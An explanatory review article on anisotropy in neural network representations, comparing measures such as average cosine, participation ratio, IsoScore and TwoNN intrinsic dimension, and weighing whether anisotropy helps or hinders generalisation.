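# Does anisotropy in neural representations help or hinder generalisation?

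## What an anisotropic representation is

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that is the input's representation at that layer. The representations of many inputs form a cloud of points, which usually stretches along a few directions, lies well to one side of the origin, or both. Researchers call such a cloud anisotropic, and one that spreads equally in every direction isotropic.

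Researchers disagree about whether this unevenness affects how well a network performs on examples it has never seen. Much of the early work on language models treated anisotropy as a defect to repair, while more recent work often defends it. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) argues for uneven spread in networks that plan by predicting future representations. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) studies image encoders trained with a penalty that pushes their representations towards an even spread over 64 dimensions. After 200 passes through the training data, one encoder's spread was still equivalent to only about 40 equally used directions.

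### From an input to a vector

An image classifier is the simplest case. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, writes the network as a function h, which maps the image to a representation, followed by a function g, the classifier head, which maps the representation to a class. The network can be split at any layer, but studies of classifiers mostly split it just before the last, where a linear function of the representation determines the class. Researchers also often discard the original head, keep the representations fixed, and train a new model on them, called a readout, which is usually linear.

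A language model represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector. Older systems used static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Newer ones compute contextual embeddings, which vary with the surrounding text. *Meaning at the Planck Scale?* (Simons, 2024) gives the example of "Planck", which gets one vector in a sentence about Planck's law of radiation and another in a sentence about data from the Planck space mission. Contextual vectors still start from a static one. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses the input layer, layer 0, as a context-free baseline when comparing the vectors for "dog" and other words across sentences.

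Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, distinguish a token's type from its occurrences. "October" is one entry in the vocabulary, but each appearance of "October" in a corpus has its own representation at each layer. One can therefore measure anisotropy in at least two point clouds in the same model. The cloud of static embeddings has one point per vocabulary entry, so a rare word counts as much as "the". The cloud of representations from running text has one point per occurrence, so common words dominate it, and a result about one cloud may not hold for the other.

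### The path through a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this debate are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design, in which the model predicts the next token from those before it.

1. The model looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix. This row is the static embedding, a vector of d numbers.
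2. An attention block takes a weighted combination of transformed vectors from the current and earlier positions, and adds the result to the token's vector.
3. A feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result as well.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 in every layer. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's representation there.
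5. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the last step as p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)), where h_L is the final state of the residual stream, LN is the normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

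Modern models also apply normalisation before each block. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Some models, such as Llama 2, leave out the subtraction. Neither version subtracts the average over tokens, so if all representations share a large common component, normalisation leaves most of it in place.

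Layers only add to the residual stream, so a large component that an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The logits are products of the final vector with the unembedding matrix, so a direction can carry most of the variance and still have little direct effect on the prediction if the matrix has little weight along it. That direction can still affect the prediction indirectly, because a large component makes the normalisation shrink all the others.

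### Mean, covariance and principal directions

A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of representations. For example, the four two-dimensional representations (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean (0, 0). The variance of each coordinate, the average squared distance from its mean, is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The covariance of the two coordinates, the average of their product after subtracting the means, is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in both off-diagonal entries.

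Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (4, 4), the same vector four times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged. Vectors that the matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors, here 4 and 1, are its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. So the rising diagonal accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance, or 80%. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

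*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, which means that all the eigenvalues are equal. The overall size of the distribution doesn't matter, but the number of dimensions in the surrounding space does. A flat round disk is isotropic in its own plane, but not in three dimensions, where its third eigenvalue is zero. A line is as anisotropic as possible because it has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

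Most real clouds lie somewhere between the line and the ball, so researchers also compute an effective dimension, which measures roughly how many directions the points spread along. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example using one such measure, the effective rank. It is 1.38 when the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and rises to 1.96, close to the maximum of 2, when they are 1.2 and 0.8.

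### Three things called anisotropy

Adding (10, 10) to each of the four points leaves the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues unchanged, but the vectors from the origin to the points now have almost the same direction. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The shift raises the cosine of every pair from 0 or −1 to at least 0.98.

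Ethayarajh defines vectors as isotropic if they are "directionally uniform", so that the average cosine between two random vectors is 0. The shift made the cloud extremely anisotropic by this definition, but changed nothing by the covariance definition. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, insist that isotropy has nothing to do with the mean.

A mean far from the origin is common. Rudman and colleagues found coordinates ranging from −32 to 198 in the mean vector of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 in more recent models, at the layers where their languages overlap most. The two model families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, also had the highest average cosines, so a high average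 cosine is at least compatible with good transfer. In static token embeddings, the shift away from the origin may account for most of the anisotropy. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that these embeddings are nearly isotropic around their own centre.

Subtracting the mean does not remove an uneven spectrum, and an uneven spectrum need not have one dominant direction. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) plots the singular values of a language model's representations of toxic and of safe text. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The plotted values fall gradually, staying above a tenth of the largest until somewhere around the 50th to 75th. The representations are clearly anisotropic, yet dozens of directions carry appreciable variance.

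Papers also use the word when a few coordinates have extreme values. A coordinate with extreme values for most inputs is called an outlier dimension or "rogue dimension". *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports such coordinates in wav2vec2, a speech model. Extreme values that appear at only a few tokens, usually the first of a text, are called massive activations. Unlike the spectrum, outliers depend on the choice of axes. In the four-point example, both coordinates have a variance of 2.5 because the long direction runs diagonally. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives one coordinate a variance of 4 and the other a variance of 1, but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. In a purely linear network, such a rotation would be harmless because the next matrix could undo it. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a nonlinear function applied to each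 coordinate separately removes this freedom to rotate, so individual coordinates can acquire a role of their own.

These properties don't always occur together in real models. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) compares two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model that fills in masked words. In English BERT, the average cosine was 0.34, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 38.5% of it. In multilingual BERT, the average cosine was 0.24 to 0.27, depending on the language, but no coordinate contributed more than about 4%, and none qualified as a major outlier.

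The mean and the dominant direction can also coincide. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, followed a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through training. In a deep layer late in training, the mean vector had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the leading singular direction of the uncentred data. Among the largest 0.1% of entries in deep layers, the mean accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared value. In a model like this, a dominant direction found without first subtracting the mean is approximately the direction of the mean itself.

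### Four meanings of generalisation

"Generalisation" also has several meanings. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses a taxonomy with five axes to sort 619 experiments in language processing alone. Four meanings cover most of the work on anisotropy.

The most common measure of generalisation is accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The underlying quantity is the population risk, which is the expected loss over that distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it on a test set not used in training, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

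Theoretical work more often concerns the generalisation gap. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the population risk minus the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the sample at hand. A smaller gap does not always mean better performance. A classifier with 80% training accuracy and 79% test accuracy has a much smaller gap than one with 99% and 92%, but most users would prefer the second.

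Transfer means performance on new tasks or classes. Researchers usually test it by fixing a network's representations and training a readout for the new classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* and found that networks with nearly identical accuracy on their original image classes could differ markedly on new ones. For some publicly released ImageNet models, the older weights transferred better than the newer ones despite lower ImageNet accuracy.

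Finally, the data can shift while the task stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the standard kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change. In concept shift, the rule changes, and in subpopulation shift, the mix of groups changes. Each can add a loss on top of the ordinary generalisation gap, and more data from the old distribution may not remove it.

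Terms for generalisation also vary between papers. Chou and colleagues describe transfer to unseen classes as "out-of-distribution generalisation", a phrase others reserve for shifted data with the same labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses "generalization gap" for the difference in risk between two distributions, not between training and test data.

### The positions

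Anisotropy has three meanings and generalisation has four, so "does anisotropy help or hinder generalisation?" could be any of several questions, and the main positions are not all answers to the same one.

- **Anisotropy harms.** On this view it makes unrelated words look alike and buries meaning under things like word frequency; *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the idea to Mu and Viswanath, who in 2018 improved static word vectors by removing the mean and the top few principal directions.
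- **Anisotropy helps.** Rudman and Eickhoff trained language models with a penalty that could raise or lower isotropy, and lowering it improved results on most of their tasks.
- **Low intrinsic dimension helps.** Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap that tightens as the number of coordinates needed to describe the representations falls.
- **High effective dimension helps.** Yadav finds that image classifiers whose final representations spread over more directions tend to be more accurate.
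- **Geometry is a by-product of training.** Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, trace anisotropy to word frequencies and to training updates that keep reinforcing certain directions, in which case it could accompany good or bad generalisation without causing either.

The claims about low and high dimension can both be true because they can refer to different measures. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a surface, which may be curved, while effective dimension is the number of straight directions over which the surface extends. A curve that winds evenly through fifty directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective dimension of about 50.

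## How anisotropy and dimension are measured

Every measure of anisotropy or dimension reduces a cloud of points to one number, and common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same cloud. The differences are easy to calculate for three artificial clouds in 100 dimensions.

- Cloud A is a round ball far from the origin. Its points follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and its mean has length 30.
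- Cloud B is a long, thin cloud centred on the origin. Its points also follow a normal distribution, with variance 901 along one direction and 1 along each of the other 99.
- Cloud C is a closed curve. As t runs from 0 to 2π, it passes through the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t).

Under the covariance definition, A and C are isotropic and B is extremely anisotropic. C is isotropic because each of its coordinates has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and no two coordinates are correlated.

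A and B nevertheless have the same uncentred second-moment matrix if the long direction of B is parallel to the mean of A. The entries of this matrix are average products of coordinates, computed without subtracting the means, so the matrix equals the covariance matrix plus a contribution from the mean. In A, the mean adds 30² = 900 along its own direction, which brings the total there to 901, while every other direction stays at 1. A researcher who forgets to subtract the mean can therefore mistake a round cloud centred away from the origin for an elongated one.

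### Average cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two representations x and y is x·y / (|x||y|), and the average cosine similarity is its mean over random pairs. Ethayarajh estimated this average from 1,000 randomly sampled words per layer. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until the representations of two random words had almost the same direction in the last layer.

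The average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean representation, once every representation has been rescaled to length 1. It therefore depends only on how far the mean of the rescaled cloud is from the origin. In cloud A, two random points have a dot product of about 900 and squared lengths of about 1,000, so the average cosine is about 0.9. In cloud B, individual cosines are often near 0.8 or −0.8, but they average to 0 because every point is as likely as its opposite.

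Rudman and colleagues centred their criticism on this, deriving six requirements from the covariance definition. A measure should not change when the whole cloud shifts, grows or rotates. It should fall as one variance outgrows the rest, and rise linearly with the number of dimensions in equal use. For a mixture of a ball and a line, it should reflect the proportions. Average cosine met only the rotation requirement. It fails as a measure of spread but remains a reasonable measure of offset, which matters when comparing representations by their cosines because a large shared mean makes them all look alike.

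The mean-norm ratio measures the offset more directly. It is the length of the mean representation divided by the mean length of the representations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside the average cosine. The ratio is about 0.95 for cloud A, and its square is the 0.9 found above. Cloud B has a ratio of zero even though 90% of its variance is in one direction, so a ratio near zero does not always mean uniform spread, contrary to the paper's interpretation.

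The cosine between x and y is also a sum over coordinates, where the i-th coordinate contributes x_i·y_i / (|x||y|). *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) averages each contribution over random pairs and finds that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate the total, as one coordinate did in English BERT. Like outliers generally, the individual contributions depend on the choice of axes, although their total does not.

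Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found much lower average cosines than earlier papers. They attributed the difference to sampling noise in studies with as few as 1,000 pairs. That explanation seems weak. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 independent pairs the standard error of the average is at most about 0.03. Differences in the choice of text or tokens are a more likely cause.

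### The partition-function score

Mu and Viswanath measured isotropy with a function that Arora and colleagues had introduced. For a unit vector c, the function Z(c) is the sum of exp(c·x) over all representations x. If the representations are distributed the same way in every direction, Z(c) is the same for every c. The score is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest, so 1 means isotropic and 0 means anisotropic. Researchers can't compute Z for every unit vector, so they use only the eigenvectors of the uncentred second-moment matrix.

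For a normally distributed cloud with mean zero, Z(c) is proportional to exp(v/2), where v is the variance along c. The score is then exp(−(λ_max − λ_min)/2), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it depends on their difference and not on their ratio. Eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.95, while eigenvalues of 20 and 10 give 0.007, although the two clouds have the same shape. If the rows of a matrix are short, all the exponentials are close to 1, and so is the score. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) computed the score for the unembedding matrices of 108 small language models and found that it varied little and was largely unrelated to the paper's other measures. The score's dependence on scale may help explain this.

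The score also depends on the mean. Clouds A and B both score about exp(−30), effectively zero, so a low score can come from either an offset or a stretch. Rudman and colleagues say that centring the data pushes the score close to 1. This is true only if the remaining eigenvalues are small or nearly equal. For example, one of their own test clouds has mean zero but scores 0.445.

They used the same cloud to argue that rotation changes the score, which rose to 0.673 and 0.669 after turns of 120 and 240 degrees. By definition the score should stay the same, because the eigenvectors turn with the cloud and every product c·x is unchanged. The cloud's eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the score should be exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, at every angle. The two higher values match exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, which is what a program returns if it uses the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of the columns.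 The reported change therefore looks like a coding error, but the objections about the mean and the scale still hold.

### The top singular-value share

A third measure is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, σ₁² / Σσᵢ². On centred data this is the fraction of the variance along the first principal direction. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) computed it on centred batches of at least 4,096 representations and averaged over batches. Cloud B has a share of 0.90. Cloud A has the same share before centring, but after centring its share is 0.01, the minimum possible in 100 dimensions.

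The share is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how the remainder is divided among the other directions. If the share is 0.5, the other half could lie in one direction or be spread across 99. Some researchers instead add up the shares of the first k directions, but this requires choosing k in advance and makes spaces of different sizes hard to compare.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

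The participation ratio takes account of the whole spectrum:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly D. One more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by a full unit but barely moves the participation ratio. They also cite an earlier finding that the top PR directions typically carry 70–80% of the variance.

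For cloud B, the eigenvalues sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 811,900, so PR = 1,000,000 / 811,900, or about 1.23. Cloud A has a PR of 100, but without centring its PR would also be about 1.23. If the top share is s, the PR must lie between 1/s and 1/s², so a top share of 0.5 gives a PR between 2 and 4.

Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy. Divide each value in the spectrum by the total to get proportions p_k, and compute

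effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

The effective rank is n when a spectrum has n equal nonzero values and no others, and 1 when it has a single nonzero value. It uses entropy, which gives small values more weight than the squaring in the participation ratio does, so it is never below the participation ratio of the same spectrum.

Papers differ in which spectrum they use. Kulkarni and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values, while others use eigenvalues. For the two eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, the effective rank is 1.38 from the eigenvalues but 1.75 from the singular values. The participation ratio also varies between papers in this way. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) defines a dimension by the participation-ratio formula with singular values in place of eigenvalues. However, its derivation starts from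 squared distances, in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance, so it seems to lead to the eigenvalue version.

The choice matters a great deal when one direction dominates, because taking square roots shrinks a ratio of 901 to 1 to about 30 to 1. Cloud B gives four very different answers:

| Effective dimension of cloud B | From eigenvalues | From singular values |
|---|---|---|
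| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 16.6 |
| Effective rank | 2.18 | 58.5 |

All four numbers are correct by their own definitions, so a statement that some representations "use about 58 dimensions" means little without the formula used to calculate that number.

### IsoScore and IsoScore*

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to meet all six of their requirements. Rudman and Eickhoff later produced IsoScore*, which they could use as a training penalty because it is differentiable and more stable on small batches. It differs from IsoScore only by adding shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix of a batch with that of a much larger sample. Both scores start from the d eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and proceed as follows.

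1. Rescale the list of eigenvalues so that its length is √d: λ̂ = √d · λ / ‖λ‖, where ‖λ‖ is the square root of Σλᵢ².
2. Compute the "isotropy defect", which is the distance from a list of ones divided by its largest possible value: δ = ‖λ̂ − 1‖ / √(2(d − √d)).
3. Convert the defect into a fraction of dimensions in use: φ = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d².
4. Stretch the result to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (dφ − 1) / (d − 1).

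The procedure looks elaborate, but most of it cancels. Expanding the squared distance in step 2 gives ‖λ̂ − 1‖² = d − 2Σλ̂ᵢ + d. The sum Σλ̂ᵢ equals √d · Σλᵢ / ‖λ‖, and Σλᵢ / ‖λ‖ is the square root of the participation ratio. So ‖λ̂ − 1‖² = 2(d − √(d·PR)), and therefore δ²(d − √d) = d − √(d·PR). Putting this into step 3 leaves φ = (√(d·PR))² / d² = PR/d. Step 4 then gives

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1).

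Rudman and Eickhoff's test case confirms the formula. It has 768 dimensions, with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in the first four and 1 in each of the others. The variances add up to 788 and their squares to 932, so PR = 788² / 932 = 666.2 and IsoScore = (666.2 − 1) / (768 − 1) = 0.867. They report 0.86 for a sample of 250,000 points, which should give a slightly low value of about 0.865.

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale. In a space of fixed dimension, the two always rank point clouds in the same order, and Rudman and colleagues' formula for converting an IsoScore into a number of dimensions in use gives exactly the participation ratio. Neuroscientists already used the participation ratio widely, but Rudman and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

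The identity also makes published scores easier to interpret. Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in every language model they tested. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of 139, so it is less extreme than it sounds. The score also depends on the model's width. A participation ratio of 50 gives an IsoScore of 0.064 in 768 dimensions and 0.012 in 4,096, so the representations of two models can spread over equally many directions and receive scores that differ by a factor of five.

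IsoScore depends on the eigenvalues only through the participation ratio, so it does not indicate which directions carry the variance. The same is true of the top share and the effective rank. Two point clouds with the same spectrum get the same score, whether or not the direction of greatest variance separates the classes in a task.

### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Intrinsic dimension needs a different kind of estimator, because a curved surface can extend in more straight directions than it has dimensions. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), the most common choice in this literature. TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second nearest, r₂.

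Suppose the points near some location lie on a d-dimensional surface with roughly constant density, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from one point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the d-dimensional ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, m^(−d), so this is also the probability that μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds m. The method's main attraction is that this probability doesn't depend on the density. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

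Taking logarithms gives −log P(μ > m) = d · log m, a straight line through the origin with slope d when plotted against log m.

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for every point and compute μ.
2. Sort the ratios, and for each one find the fraction F of points whose ratio is no larger.
3. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

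Facco and colleagues tested the method on samples of 2,500 points. The estimated dimension was 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to avoid edges. The third step, which leaves out the largest tenth of the ratios, matters for data with heavy tails. In a 20-dimensional example with many distant points, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

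Noise is a harder problem. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 further directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2, the correct value for a plane. With more points it rose, because the nearest neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them. They recommend computing the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

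The direction of the error varies. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data. Facco and colleagues reported overestimates for normally distributed data and for cubes with sharp edges, while Hadfield found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. A difference of one or two between two networks' estimates is therefore weak evidence that their dimensions differ, especially if the networks differ in noise or density.

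The derivation also assumes independent sampling. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has dimension 1, and the TwoNN estimate diverged. Almost every point has two neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the slope becomes infinite. They prefer an estimator based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional surface, the tree's length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), so the rate of growth gives d. On the helix, this estimator converged to 1.

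A language model's representations can also violate the independence assumption, since tokens from the same passage share a context. To reduce the resulting correlations, Razzhigaev and colleagues shuffled their representations before dividing them into batches.

### The three clouds compared

Clouds B and C show that intrinsic dimension and anisotropy have little to do with each other. Cloud C is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but its participation ratio is 100 and its IsoScore is 1. Cloud B has nearly all its variance along one direction, yet specifying a point in it takes 100 coordinates.

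| Measure | Cloud A (shifted ball) | Cloud B (long and thin) | Cloud C (winding curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Top share, centred | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.23 | 100 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| True intrinsic dimension | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Therefore, neither low intrinsic dimension nor anisotropy implies the other. Evidence that networks with low intrinsic dimension generalise well is not, by itself, evidence that anisotropy helps. The two properties may still occur together in trained networks, but only measurements can establish that.

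Less extreme clouds show the same gap. Hadfield plots 1,000 points in a plane, with a participation ratio of 1.51 (the singular-value version) and a TwoNN estimate of 1.94. Rudman and colleagues sampled three two-dimensional clouds in which one variance was 1, 3 or 75 times the other. They estimated intrinsic dimension with a different nearest-neighbour method and got 2.0 for all three.

The curve also shows why scale matters in practice. It bends so sharply that points only a tenth of a radian apart in t are about as far from each other as points on opposite sides. TwoNN would therefore need at least several hundred random points to detect that the curve is one-dimensional. With a few dozen, most points have no close neighbour, and the data look high-dimensional.

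### Sample size and noise

The participation ratio has a bias that is easy to derive. For centred data it can also be written as

PR = (average of |x|²)² / (average of (x·y)²)

where x and y are independent random representations. If all the lengths are equal, this is simply 1 divided by the average squared cosine. Computing the covariance matrix from P inputs amounts to averaging over all pairs from the sample, including each input paired with itself. Those self-pairs have a cosine of 1 and make up a fraction 1/P of the total. They raise the average squared cosine by about 1/P, so

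1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/P.

Chun and colleagues derive this law, with an extra term 1/Q for studies that record only Q neurons from a larger population. That term drops out for artificial networks, because researchers can read every coordinate. The law assumes that the representations have roughly equal length, and the bias is larger if a few are much longer than the rest.

If a cloud's true participation ratio is 100, an estimate from 100 inputs will therefore be about 50. Rudman and Eickhoff saw the same effect in IsoScore, which fell well below the correct value when their 768-dimensional test case had fewer points than dimensions. For 700 points, the law predicts a participation ratio of about 341 and an IsoScore of 0.44, about half the true value of 0.87. Rudman and Eickhoff advise using many more points than dimensions.

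That advice is sound for nearly isotropic clouds but stricter than necessary for very anisotropic ones, because the bias depends on the true participation ratio and not directly on the dimension of the space. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) computes IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per layer and average cosine from 1,000 pairs. With that many tokens, a true participation ratio of 50 measures as 49.5, but one of 1,000 measures as 833. Small samples therefore make isotropic and anisotropic models look more alike than they are.

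One of the two main remedies is shrinkage, as in IsoScore*, which replaces the batch's covariance matrix with (1 − ζ) times that matrix plus ζ times the covariance matrix of a large sample, where ζ lies between 0 and 1. The other, used by Chun and colleagues, is to leave out every term in which an index repeats, including the self-pairs. They tried this on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096 coordinates per representation. Their corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but its rise and fall across the layers was still visible.

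Noise in the representations has the opposite effect and raises the measured dimension. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's representation over a limited number of contexts, which leaves random error in every direction. Suppose ten directions have a true variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 dimensions. The participation ratio rises from 10 to about 39, because a thousand small variances add up. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between them, since independent errors cancel on average. Chun and colleagues use the same idea with two repeated measurements.

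### Which layer, which tokens, and weights or activations

Results also depend on which layers are measured, and in GPT-2 the pattern across layers differs between three measures. Of the three, only Ethayarajh's average cosine shows deeper layers becoming more anisotropic, with a steep rise in the last few layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the top singular-value share is highest in the middle layers of every decoder they tested, including GPT-2, but stays fairly level in encoders such as BERT. Rudman and colleagues found no significant fall in IsoScore from the earlier layers to the later ones.

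The choice of tokens can matter even more. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls, which seems to contradict Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers. But Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues used tokens from running text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one token with an extremely long vector can make the first singular value dominate. The difference in tokens therefore probably explains the apparent conflict, but this isn't established because the studies also used different models and texts.

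Averaging over tokens also changes the result. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* represents each code sample by the average over its tokens, which preserves the shared mean but shrinks the variation around it. If each new point were the average of ten independent points from cloud A, the average cosine would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, while IsoScore would still be 1. Tokens from one sample are not independent, so the effect would be weaker, but cosines from averaged representations are not comparable with cosines from single tokens.

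Rudman and Eickhoff computed IsoScore* on the token vectors from all layers together, so differences between the layers' means count as variance. They computed TwoNN only on the vectors of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, so the two measures describe different sets of vectors.

Finally, some studies measure a weight matrix instead of the representations. The unembedding matrix is a popular choice because its rows, one per vocabulary entry, form a cloud of points that does not depend on the choice of text. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the effective rank of this matrix with that of the last token's final representations. The two showed little correlation across their models, and the rank of the representations changed much less with training settings such as batch size than the rank of the matrix did. Within the unembedding matrix, effective rank and average cosine varied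 together, though not linearly. A finding about the geometry of the weights therefore needs to be tested separately on the representations.

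## The case that anisotropy hinders

The view that anisotropy is a defect rests on two arguments. First, search engines, clustering programs and many tests of meaning compare representations by their cosine, so if every pair has a cosine near 1, related and unrelated words become hard to tell apart. Second, a model with 768 coordinates whose representations all lie in a narrow cone seems to waste most of the space it could use to draw finer distinctions.

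The similarity argument needs more than a high average cosine. Write two representations as m + a and m + b, where m is a shared mean much longer than a and b. Their cosine is then approximately

1 − |a − b|² / (2|m|²),

counting only the parts of a and b at right angles to m. A large mean squeezes the cosines into a narrow band near 1, but the pair with the smaller distance between a and b still gets the higher score. A ranking therefore survives fairly well, while a fixed threshold may not. The damage is greater if a few directions make up most of |a − b|² and have little to do with meaning, because the cosine then mostly compares those few directions. If this happens in real models, removing the mean and the dominant directions should improve similarity scores.

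### Static word vectors

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, tried this on word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets of static 300-dimensional word vectors. In both, the length of the mean vector was more than a third of the vectors' average length. After centring, a few directions still accounted for much of the remaining variance, and a word's position along the top two depended strongly on how common the word was. Their correction has three steps.

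1. Subtract the mean of all the word vectors from each vector.
2. Find the principal directions of the centred vectors.
3. Remove each vector's component along the top D directions, where D is about one hundredth of the number of coordinates.

The third step improved most scores, even though people who simplify data usually discard the weakest directions and keep the strongest. Mu and Viswanath scored pairs of words by cosine and computed the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Word2vec improved on all seven datasets, by at most 2.3 points. GloVe gained between 1.3 and 5.6 points on six and lost 2.6 on the seventh. When they represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, the correlation with human ratings rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec.

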